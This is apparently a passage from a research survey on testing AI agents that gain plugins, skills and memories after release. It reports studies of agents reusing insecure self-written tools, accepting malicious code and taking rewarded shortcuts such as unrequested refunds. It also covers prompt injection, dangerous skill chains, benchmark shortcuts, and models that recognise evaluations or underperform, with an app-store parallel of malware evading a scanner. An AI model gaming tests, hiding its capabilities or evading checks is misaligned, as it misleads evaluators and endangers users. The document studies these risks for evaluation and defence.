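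The paper concludes that the quality of the skill library limits these agents more than their ability to search it. The benchmark's skills were about 2.5 times as likely as the public ones to include scripts the agent could run. The conclusion is plausible, but Terminal-Bench has no matched skills, so the result could reflect either a poor library or tasks on which no skill would help.

The capability of an agent that can search for skills depends partly on what other people have published. Suppose an evaluator tests the agent in September with search switched on, and it fails a task. If someone publishes a good skill for that task in October, the agent's pass rate on it can rise even though the firm running the agent has changed nothing. While building *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in spring 2026 (with some double-counting), up from 37,000 in their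 January snapshot.

### Writing a plugin

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, describe an agent that writes skills and keeps them:

1. When no stored skill fits the task, the agent calls a skill-creation function and specifies the purpose, inputs and outputs.
2. The system writes the instruction file, then any scripts, and often tests for those scripts.
3. It runs the tests in a sandbox. If one fails, the agent reads the error, patches the skill and tries again. Skills without tests get a weaker check, based on whether they run and on the attempt they came from.
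4. The system stores the accepted skill along with a file for notes about it.
5. At the start of each later task, the agent sees a catalog of stored skills. It can load one, add notes on what went wrong, merge it with a similar skill or drop it.

Step 3 is the weak point because the same system writes the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that writes its own tools and discards them when the task is over. The agent starts with only a command line. After every step, the harness prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, the agent writes a script and runs it like any other command. For a problem in a library catalog, for example, it wrote a script that displayed the catalog's binary record files as readable text.

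### Self-written skills that lowered scores

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of their SkillsBench agents, using two sessions per task. In the first session, the agent received the task with all its skills removed, plus Anthropic's skill for writing skills. The agent was told to write something reusable and not to solve the task. In the second session, the same agent started fresh and attempted the task with only the new skills.

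All three agents scored lower than they did with no skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell by 8.1 points (from 43.0% to 34.9%), Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11.3 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5. Human-chosen skills had raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points.

The team read through twelve runs with especially large differences and found several causes:

- Codex and Gemini CLI mostly ignored the new skills. Ten of the twelve runs contain no sign that the agent ever looked at them.
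- In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skill could use up the effort needed for the task. On one task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill but never submitted it.
- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimeters, and the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand or so. (The team later changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading too, so this example is less clear-cut than it looks.)

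They also found that the clearest success was close to cheating. The agent had written the skill in the environment where it was later tested, and the skill listed the exact components to fix.

These causes don't fully explain the drop. An agent's score should stay roughly the same if it never opens a skill, and the lost effort affected only Claude Code, which had the smallest drop. For Codex and Gemini CLI, the only remaining cause is bad advice, but the agents in the audited runs mostly hadn't read it. The result is good evidence that this way of writing skills doesn't work, but weaker evidence about why.

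### Self-made tools that helped

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result on 75 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-5.5. Their agents attempted each task without skills, then turned the record of a usable attempt into a skill. With these skills, Codex's score rose from 44.8% to 47.5%, Claude Code's from 42.4% to 44.3% and MUSE-Autoskill's from 47.0% to 53.4%. Hermes, a different agent, rose from 37.2% to 51.9% when given MUSE-Autoskill's skills, compared with 48.0% when given human-written ones.

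Each skill went back to the task it came from, so the test partly measures how well an agent can reuse a solution it has already found. The published scores also show where the gain came from. MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks. Without skills, it scored 74.9% on those 47, and

$$0.749 \times \frac{47}{75} \approx 0.47,$$

which is its whole average over the 75 tasks. It must therefore have scored zero on the other 28. The same calculation for human-written skills gives about 24% on those 28 tasks. So its own skills made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, while human-written skills also let it do some that it had never managed. An evaluator who had allowed several attempts per task before release would probably have found most of what the self-written skills added.

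*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-written skills carry over to new cases. It has 20 tasks with a total of 100 variants, such as the same form to fill in with different data. A model wrote skills from one variant of each task, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on all the variants. The agent passed 10% without skills, 27% to 31% with model-written skills, depending on which of four methods produced them, and 74.5% with human-written skills. It did about as well on the new variants as on the original ones, so the skills were more than stored answers. But the team chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill, which makes any skill look useful. On the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that three agents running the stronger GPT-5.5 gained only 1 to 5 points from their own skills and about 30 from human-written ones.

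Tools written during a task also helped, at least with capable models. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Xia and colleagues measured gains of 3 to 5 points for four models, including a rise from 70.6% to 75.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On a random sample of 50 of those problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 62% to 76%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The baseline agent had only a command line, so part of the gain came from rebuilding editing and search tools that many harnesses already include. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the agent that wrote its own tools beat one with hand-built tools by 2.2 points.

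### What a model can add to its own instructions

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) helps reconcile these results. Six models each tried to improve expert-written skills thirty times in a row, without any task or test result to learn from. Each model then used its own final version. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7%, and the first rewrite alone lowered it by 7.1 points.

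To identify what had been lost, the team had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version, then checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. After thirty rewrites, 84% of the points found in all ten skills had survived, but only 23% of those found in none. Recent models differed widely in how many of the latter they kept. On SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, kept 37%, the highest share of the six models, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September, kept 7%. Restoring the lost points that the model had never included on its own recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost percentage points, while restoring all the other lost points recovered 4.4.

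So a skill is valuable largely for what the model wouldn't have written without it. A skill the model writes from its own knowledge adds little, unless the model learns something from outside while writing it.

| Study | What the agent had to learn from | Where it used the result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *SkillsBench* | The task's instructions and files, but no attempt at solving it | The same task | −8.1 to −11.5 |
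| Guo and colleagues | An expert's skill, with no feedback | Tasks for that skill | −10.3 to −23.0, compared with the expert's version |
| Lin and colleagues, SkillsBench tasks | A record of its own attempt | The same task | +1.8 to +6.5 |
| Xia and colleagues, 500 problems | The results of its commands so far | The rest of the same problem | +3.2 to +4.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | One example, in some cases with feedback | Mostly new variants | +17 to +21 |

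The last row fits less well, because skills that a model wrote in a single pass without feedback did about as well as the others. The low starting score probably accounts for some of that, and the agent opened most of the skills, unlike in the SkillsBench runs. But when Zhong and colleagues extended the process to four rounds on one group of tasks, accuracy rose and then fell sharply when the model reviewed its own work, and kept rising when it could question a teacher. The teacher had access to the human-written skills, so it was also passing on some of their content.

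If outside information is what makes a tool useful, self-made tools should help most where an agent can easily check its results, as in offensive cybersecurity. Human-written skills seem likely to help least there. No experiment here tested this directly.

### Flawed tools and bad habits

An agent that stores its own tools and notes may also behave differently later, even if its pass rate hardly changes. Shao and colleagues tested both tools and notes, and they use the term "misevolution" for cases where such self-improvement causes unintended harm. In one of their examples, a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had accumulated notes.

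An agent worked through 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could store the tool it wrote for it. The second task was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file with a path leading out of the folder and into the system's files. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

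Across eight models, the agents were unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", but 76% is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. In 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the stored tool itself had a security flaw. In another 20% to 40%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. With 25 cases, one case is worth four points, so the ranking of the models means little. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, came out safest by one case.)

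The team also created 371 test cases by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then had agents turn the projects into tools. The highest refusal rate among the six models was 7.3%.

A third test concerned memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which a bad shortcut had been rewarded in an agent's past. A customer service agent, for instance, might remember that refunds had earned high ratings and offer one that nobody had asked for. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memories. In a longer simulation, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave one unreasonable customer a refund, received a high rating, and was much less safe by round 60.

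### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on eleven newer models in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The team includes several of the original researchers, so the replication is not fully independent. Agents reused a stored tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Ten of the eleven models took the shortcut in at least 90% of the customer service cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in none of the 40.

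The report gives an unsafe rate of zero for tool reuse before the agents began to change themselves, but that rate could only be zero because an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one. A more useful comparison would be an agent that writes new code for the second job, since that code might have the same flaw, but neither study's main results include one. Ten of the models already gave unsafe answers to 40% to 80% of the sales cases without any memories, so those cases partly measure something other than the effect of memories.

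The clearest evidence on propensity comes from warning the agents that downloaded code might be unsafe. With the warning, Gemini 3 Pro went from accepting 95% of the malicious projects to 3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86% to 3%. These models could evidently recognize the danger but didn't usually look for it, which a test of capability alone would not have revealed. Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS hardly changed, and the results don't show whether they failed to notice the malicious code or noticed it and carried on. All 371 projects were malicious, so the figures also don't show how many harmless ones a warned agent would reject.

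Reminders helped less with tools the agents had written themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40% unsafe reuse, and Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%, a difference of three cases. Writing secure code depends partly on capability, so this test measures a mix of capability and safety.

The settings are quite artificial. In the 40 memory cases, the researchers wrote the misleading experiences themselves, so the results show what such memories can do to an agent but not how often a deployed agent would acquire them. In the original study, agents received the malicious projects as one long text, without the reviews or download counts a real user might consult. The coding experiment is more realistic because that agent built up its notes while solving real software problems, although the harmful requests still came from a test.

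### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In another experiment, closer to actual use, Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could change their own standing instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in a web page for the agent to follow.

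The agents became slightly safer. The number of successful attacks fell from 1 to 0 for MiniMax M2.1, from 11 to 10 and from 7 to 4 for two other models, and from 16 to 10 for the weakest model. The researchers attribute this to the many warnings on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. If they are right, the direction of the change depended on what the agents happened to read, and a forum where posts favored speed over caution might have made them less safe.

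The agents stored what they had learned in many places, including new text files, logs, skills, Python code and the standing instructions. An evaluator who compared only the list of installed plugins before and after those 48 hours would have missed most of it.

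## What testing before release can cover in advance

Evaluators who expect an agent to gain plugins can try to allow for them before release. They can test the agent with many combinations of existing plugins. They can also give it the best tools available, see what it can do, and check that its capabilities stay below the dangerous level by a safety margin. A more ambitious option is to let a copy of the agent collect plugins and memories in a simulation and watch how it changes.

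### Covering every pair of plugins

Suppose the software firm lets its copy of Codex use 30 optional plugins, each of which is on or off. There are $2^{30}$ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at an hour each would take more than 120,000 years.

Software testers have the same problem with optional settings, and they often settle for covering every pair. Thirty plugins make 435 pairs, and each pair has four states: both on, only one on, only the other on, and both off. Testers call a list of configurations that includes every state of every pair a covering array. For 30 plugins, eight configurations are enough:

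1. In configuration 1, turn every plugin off.
2. Turn each plugin on in exactly four of the other seven configurations, and give no two plugins the same four.

There are $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ ways to choose four configurations out of seven, so there are enough for 30 plugins. To see why this covers every pair, take any two plugins. Both are off in configuration 1. Each is on in four of the remaining seven, and since four plus four is more than seven, they must both be on in at least one. Their two sets of four are different but equally large, so each plugin is also on somewhere that the other is off. (Seven configurations would be too few. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that seven can cover at most 15 plugins.)

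For three of the firm's plugins, the plan might look like this:

| Configuration | Database connector | Website skill | Slide-deck skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | off |
| 5 | on | off | on |
| 6 | off | on | on |
| 7 | off | off | on |
| 8 | off | off | on |

Configurations 2, 3 and 4 look identical here but differ in the other 27 plugins. If the firm adds a 31st plugin, the evaluator assigns it to one of the five unused sets of four configurations and reruns only those four. The other four results remain valid as long as nothing else has changed.

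### What pairwise coverage misses

No configuration in the table has all three plugins on, so these eight tests could not reveal a leak that requires the agent to read customer data from the database, put it into slides and publish the slides on the website.

Covering triples takes more configurations, though not an impossible number. Thirty plugins make 4,060 triples with eight states each, and a random configuration has a one-in-eight chance of containing any given state. After $N$ random configurations, the expected number of missing states is

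$$4060 \times 8 \times \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^N,$$

which falls below 1 at $N = 78$. Some list of 78 configurations must therefore cover every triple, and a carefully designed list can be shorter.

A bigger problem is that covering arrays suit ordinary software, where a bad pair of settings usually fails every time, but an agent can have two plugins installed and use neither. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a relevant skill in only 54% of its runs in OpenHands. If it opened two skills independently at that rate, it would open both in about 29% of runs on tasks that called for both. The evaluator therefore needs tasks that give the agent a reason to combine plugins, and several runs of each task.

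When a configuration does badly, the cause may be hard to find. Configurations 2 to 8 each have about 17 plugins on, so the cause could be any one of them or any of about 136 pairs. One faulty plugin can also hide other problems, because an agent that stops early never reaches the step where they would have appeared.

Testing eight configurations can reveal a conspicuous failure, but measuring how two plugins affect each other's gains takes many more runs. The evaluator has to compare four conditions: neither plugin, each one alone, and both. For pass rates near 50%, with $n$ independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the CTIFoundry experiment, the skill and the tools together raised the score by 0.021 more than the sum of their separate gains. If that score were a pass rate, it would take about 9,000 runs per condition to distinguish this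 effect from zero at two standard errors. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number somewhat.

Tests run before release cover only plugins the evaluator has a copy of, which leaves out most of what an agent could find in a public directory.

### How plugins interfere with one another

Plugins share one context, so they can affect each other even when their code never interacts. If two skills have similar descriptions, the model may pick the wrong one. Instructions can also conflict. For example, a website skill might tell the agent never to stop for confirmation while a database skill requires confirmation before every deletion, and nobody has decided which instruction takes priority.

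There is little evidence on how much this changes capability. SkillsBench found smaller gains on tasks with four or more skills, which is consistent with interference, but CTIFoundry found a small effect in the opposite direction.

There is more work on security. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,500 skills from ClawHub, a public directory used by OpenClaw agents, looking partly for skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, one skill might fetch text from an untrusted web page, and another might run commands built from whatever text it receives. Their system reads each skill's documentation and code and lists its capabilities, each as a type of resource and a level of access. It then places these on a graph and applies rules about which links are risky, so it can look for dangerous chains without trying every combination. The high-risk skills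 formed one connected network.

That result may be less serious than it sounds. A link on the graph means that one skill's output could feed another in a risky way, not that anyone has carried out an attack. If the labels are broad, such as "reads files" or "uses the network", one would expect something close to a single large network. However, the team cites an earlier experiment in which chains of individually harmless tools produced attack success rates above 90%, so the danger isn't purely theoretical.

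The graph and the covering array work well together. The graph could flag the chain from database to slides to website that the eight configurations miss, and the evaluator could then add a ninth configuration to test it. But the graph can flag only what its rules cover, so it would probably miss two skills whose instructions merely contradict each other.

### Strong elicitation and a safety margin

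Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the best performance a system is capable of. They can give the agent good tools, let it try many times, and rewrite their prompts after failures. A safety margin then allows for whatever they missed and whatever people add later. If $S$ is the measured score, $T$ the score at which the developer would require stronger safeguards, and $m$ the margin, the agent counts as safely below the limit only if

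$$S + m < T.$$

The margin has to cover random error in the score, any shortfall in elicitation, and the gain from future plugins, which is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the limit is 60% and the agent scores 40%. Adding the average gain from SkillsBench, 16.6 points, gives 56.6%, which is below the limit, but adding the natural science gain of 28.8 points gives 68.8%, which is above it. The outcome depends on which gain is used, and the evidence for choosing one over the other is weak.

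Developers can also build in a safety margin without specifying its size. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using early-warning evaluations and applying safety measures before a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for its danger thresholds. This is sensible, but the warning may come too late if a single plugin can cause a large jump in capability.

Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine aspects of a test, including the reasoning setting, the tools and the software around the model. If evaluators get 95% of the available performance on each aspect and the effects are independent, they see $0.95^9$, or 63%, of the total. At 90% on each, they see 39%. The paper stresses that independence is a simplification, since strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another.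 Still, an evaluator who checked each aspect separately and found it nearly perfect could easily set too small a margin.

A margin works best when capability grows gradually, and fails when a plugin supplies the one thing an agent was missing. No reasonable margin would have covered the jump of nearly 67 points on the flood task in SkillsBench. Long tasks with one step the agent can't do pose a similar problem, because the agent scores zero until somebody supplies that step.

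Adding a margin to the test score also fails if the agent didn't really try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognize evaluations more often than it thinks. Anthropic raises these points about misaligned models, not plugins, but a margin added to a deliberately low score still starts from too low a baseline.

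Margins are even less useful for propensities. A margin would have to be 45 points wide to allow for the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured in their coding agent, and hardly any agent could pass a test that strict. A model such as Astra, which already meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, has no capability margin left, so its safety depends on whether the safeguards still work after someone adds a plugin.

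### Tools and harnesses in system cards

How much margin a result needs depends on what the evaluators gave the agent. Developers describe their tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for models released by 2025. Three of them reported specific methods:

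| Model | Cybersecurity tests | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code editor, terminal, automatic summaries of long runs | Tools and agent harnesses, prompts revised after failures, a "helpful-only" version of the model | Extended reasoning in alignment tests |
| GPT-5 | Tools, 12 attempts per challenge | Not specified | Several attempts per task in tests of AI self-improvement |
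| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools, an agent harness, 10 to 50 attempts | Prompt engineering | Agent harness in tests of AI research and deception, with 50 retries for deception |

OpenAI also used a helpful-only version, extra software and special prompts "where relevant", but the card didn't specify which tests used them. The comparison found no mention of such methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

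The cyber tools it names are general-purpose, and extra attempts help with almost any task. It lists no test in which evaluators gave an agent a set of skills written by specialists in the relevant field, which is the kind of plugin with the largest measured gains.

The cards for late 2026 show that the tested configuration and the released one can still differ. The evaluation organization METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on November 9. METR used the model through Anthropic's API and also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information, so access to a model doesn't show an outside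 tester how its developer uses it.

In a biology trial of Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in 16 hours without the model, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational trouble, which the card attributes at least partly to particular product interfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's abilities. A plugin that fixed those problems might improve the results without any change to the model. It probably wouldn't fix the poor judgment about novelty that the card also describes, so the size of the improvement is hard to guess.

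After launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the model's card on September 22 and, a week later, an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had also updated the Codex harness when it released the model. Adding an appendix is a sensible response to a new kind of agent, but OpenAI can write one only for products it knows about, and the firm's copy of Codex, which uses the firm's own plugins, will never have one.

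Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation, separate ones for cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and a section on whether the model recognizes evaluations and deliberately underperforms in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Such sections are most useful for later comparisons if they list the exact tools, permissions, number of attempts and harness version. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of academic articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and they propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such settings.

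### Letting the agent change in a sandbox

Covering arrays and margins both assume that an agent doesn't change during testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how it changes. Evaluators would map the behaviors a system could develop, then forecast how a particular copy is likely to change.

For the map, they propose a sandbox in which copies of the system go through long series of interactions, over many sessions and in parallel:

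1. The agent receives tasks. Evaluators can write these in advance, simulated users can respond to what the agent does, or the agent can choose its own next step.
2. It gets feedback from fixed rules, from simulated people or from its own reflection.
3. It updates its memory, its files or whatever else it learns through.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend its learning and run capability and propensity tests. The agent then carries on from where it was.

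Suspending learning in step 4 also keeps the agent from learning from the tests, which was one of Barez's worries. The result is a record of how the behavioral profile changed over time. An evaluator can use it to estimate, for example, how often ordinary use lowers the refusal rate, or how much effort an attacker would need to cause the same change.

To study plugins, the sandbox would also need a simulated directory and simulated colleagues who install things. There are even more possible installation histories than sets of plugins. For example, there are about 109 trillion ways to choose ten of the 30 plugins and install them one after another. The order can matter because one plugin may write something into memory that affects how the agent uses the next. A sandbox can therefore only sample histories, and its results depend on how realistic the sample is.

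The records can then train a predictive monitor. Each training example pairs an agent's state and its subsequent interactions with the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. Given the current state of the firm's agent and its likely tasks next week, a monitor might estimate a one-in-five chance that the agent's refusal rate will fall below 90%. Pacchiardi and colleagues want these probabilities to be calibrated, so that events with a forecast of one in five happen about a fifth of the time. They also want the monitor to warn when an agent is becoming harder to predict or when someone seems to be steering it.

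The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. The working example it cites predicts how a language model's behavior changes as evidence builds up within one context. Predicting the behavior of an agent that installs plugins and keeps memories for months is much harder.

### Small differences and multiple end states

A monitor can forecast only if similar agents with similar experiences remain similar. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference $d_0$ grows exponentially,

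$$d_t \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Weather forecasts become useless after a while for this reason, even though meteorologists know the equations well. If differences between two agents doubled every session, measuring their starting states ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 3.3 sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think something like this is plausible for learning systems, though they don't claim to have found it. It could easily happen through plugins. A slightly different request could lead an agent to install a different skill, which would then affect every later session where the agent uses it.

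They point out that a single pair of diverging histories can demonstrate chaos, but ruling it out requires a guarantee about every possible state. Even demonstrating chaos takes some care with language models, because their output is usually partly random and two identical copies will drift apart anyway. An evaluator would need to check whether copies with slightly different starts drift apart faster than identical ones.

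Another obstacle is that an agent may have several stable end states, called attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns. If it starts near one pattern, it settles there, and watching it do so reveals nothing about the others. An agent with memory could behave similarly, because what it has stored affects what it looks up and does next. For example, if it records that one publisher's skills worked well, it may keep choosing that publisher, and each success strengthens the habit.

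So a sandbox in which every history ends well is only limited reassurance. If $n$ independent histories all end well, the largest failure rate $p$ still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if 300 simulated histories show no problems, as many as 1% of deployed agents could still end up in a bad state, which is 1,000 agents out of 100,000. This estimate also assumes that real users resemble the simulated ones. A sandbox modeled on Moltbook, with its many safety warnings, wouldn't show how agents change on a forum with more reckless posts. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for inputs that the sandbox left out.

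### Designing agents that are easier to forecast

Whether real systems have these problems is an empirical question, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's agents to find out. They also suggest that developers choose designs that evaluators can handle:

- **Contractive updates** make differences between copies shrink with each step. If each update removes a tenth of a difference, only about a tenth of it remains after 22 updates. Plugins don't fade like this, since an installed plugin stays until someone removes it. Memories and permissions that expire would come closest.
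- **Intrinsic objectives** affect what a system seeks out. Curiosity takes it to states that evaluators might otherwise never see but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A preference for the familiar makes it steadier but can trap it in a bad end state.
- **Gated adaptation** stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. A harness could allow five new plugins, for example, and then require a test before the sixth.
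- **Circuit breakers** pause or undo learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. For plugins, the harness would have to restore earlier memory and instruction files too.

Gates look like the most practical of these measures for plugins. A harness can block an installation, and it can count to five plugins without a working forecast, whereas a circuit breaker depends on how well its monitor works. The right number of plugins is a guess until someone measures how quickly agents drift. Pacchiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that adopting any of these measures would be voluntary, and that market pressure won't persuade every developer.

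### Does a strong test already set the limit?

A skeptic could object that much of the testing after release is unnecessary. If expert evaluators give an agent excellent tools and many attempts, they should find roughly the most it can do, and a plugin from a public directory is unlikely to extend that. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a similar objection, that fine-tuning, attack testing and elicitation already map a system's possible behavior, and reply that current practice does not account for the specific experiences a deployed system will have.

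That reply is stronger for propensities than for capabilities, where the skeptic has some good evidence. General-purpose tools added little to GPT-4 agents in 2024, and a library of skills for scientific software added little to GPT-6 Astra. The skills that MUSE-Autoskill wrote for itself mostly made it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

A test before release can set an upper limit on what a system will be able to do only if the evaluators' tools are at least as good as any that come later. General-purpose tools aren't good enough where performance depends on a specialist's procedure, and the Mythos 5.2 biology trial had trouble even with the tools it used. Evaluators also can't include a method that nobody has published yet.

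High scores can be misleading too. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks and found many cases where the agent had used a shortcut. In one, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting network got full marks by reproducing a published optimal design. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut had inflated the score by 0.45 to 1.00.

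An inflated score on a safety test errs on the side of caution, but it is a poor baseline for judging later changes. If an agent already gets full marks through a shortcut, its score can't rise when a plugin gives it the real ability. Conversely, a search plugin could raise a score just by finding the published answers. The team therefore recommends checking for shortcuts again whenever the agent or its harness changes.

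The objection is most convincing for offensive cybersecurity, where general tools are enough for much of the work and an agent can often tell whether it has succeeded. It is weaker for biology and doesn't apply to refusal rates. Evaluators could test it by running the same tasks twice, first with their strongest configuration and then with the best specialist skills they could find or commission added to it. A gain of ten points would mean that the original score was not an upper limit. If the score barely changed even though it had room to rise, they would have some reason to think that similar skills won't add much after release.

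## What Chrome and Android store review missed

The firm's copy of Codex got its slide-deck package from a public directory, and nobody at the firm read the package before it ran. The firm was relying, probably without thinking about it, on whatever admission review the directory does, meaning the check a store or marketplace makes before it lists a plugin or an update. Directories of agent plugins are too new to show how well such review works over many years, but Google has reviewed browser extensions and phone apps for more than a decade, and researchers have studied what got through.

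Browser extensions are the closer parallel. They are small packages, mostly from outside developers, that people add to a program they already use. Many can read whatever that program displays, including email and bank accounts.

### What the stores check

A Chrome extension is a compressed bundle of code and other files. One of the files, the manifest, lists the permissions the extension wants, such as access to the browsing history or to particular websites. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* describes roughly these steps:

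1. A developer submits a new extension or a new version of an existing one.
2. Automated systems check it against the store's policies.
3. Reviewers examine some submissions more closely. Reasons include a new developer, large changes to the code, and requests for risky permissions such as access to every website.
4. Google publishes the extension, usually within a few days, or rejects it and tells the developer which policy it violated.
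5. Google reviews published extensions again from time to time, and sometimes after complaints from users.

Every submission gets the automated check, but only some get a manual one, according to Google's *Check on your review status*.

Google can also act after publication. For a minor violation, the developer typically has 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. For a more serious one, Google removes the listing at once, but installed copies keep running for several weeks before Chrome disables them. Users can then re-enable them. If an extension contains malware, Chrome disables every installed copy and users can't re-enable it.

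Google reports running more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in its Play store. Generative AI models now help its human reviewers find malicious patterns, and Google checks apps again after publication.

### Behavior that arrives after the check

Google announced Bouncer, its first automatic scanner for Android apps, in February 2012. It checked new and existing apps for known malware without requiring developers to go through an approval process. Within months, *Dissecting the Android Bouncer* (Oberheide and Miller, 2012) presented ways to fingerprint the scanner's environment. An app that detects the scanner can behave well until it reaches a real phone, much as a model that recognizes an evaluation can behave more cautiously during it.

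An app doesn't need to recognize the scanner if its harmful code isn't in the package yet. Android lets apps load code from outside while they are running. In *Execute This!*, Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues (2014) pointed out that malware can use this feature to add malicious functions after a store has inspected it. Bouncer analyzed apps before they reached users, so it couldn't catch code that an app fetched later. The paper also found that careless use of the feature had made a considerable number of legitimate apps vulnerable. Poeplau and colleagues proposed changing Android itself, which makes sense because the new code reaches the phone without going through the store.

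Chrome has since closed part of this gap. Manifest V3, the current version of its extension format, requires developers to put all of an extension's code in the package. But data from a server can still change what an extension does. For example, an extension might open whichever search page a server specifies each morning. Its code is the same whether the server sends the address of a well-known search engine or a fake one. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) note in *Two Heads are Better Than One* that some malicious extensions stay harmless until a certain time has passed or a remote signal arrives. A reviewer who tests such an extension before then would not see the malicious behavior.

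### What a 96.5% detection rate lets through

The best-known figure for Chrome comes from Google's own researchers. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, describe WebEval, a system that detected malicious extensions at a measured rate of 96.5%. Over three years they found 9,523 of them, nearly a tenth of all extensions that developers submitted. If 10,000 malicious extensions arrive and the system catches 96.5%, the number that pass is

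$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.965) = 350.$$

That is still much better than having no review. If one submission in ten is malicious, those 10,000 would arrive with about 90,000 harmless ones. If all the harmless ones pass, the store lists 90,350 extensions, of which 350 are malicious. A user who picks an extension at random then has about a one in 260 chance of getting a malicious one, compared with one in ten without review.

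The share of malicious extensions that a store catches is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, because most of them never reach many people. Jagpal and colleagues report that fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection and infected more than 50 million Chrome users, an average of over half a million each.

The calculation also treats each submission as a single attempt. An attacker whose extension fails can change it and try again. If each new version had an independent 3.5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give a

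$$1 - 0.965^{20} \approx 51\%$$

chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer who has seen one version should find the next easier to recognize. How much that helps depends on whether the store compares new submissions with old ones.

The 350 is probably a minimum, because researchers can only calculate a detection rate from malicious extensions that someone has identified.

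### Months and years in the store

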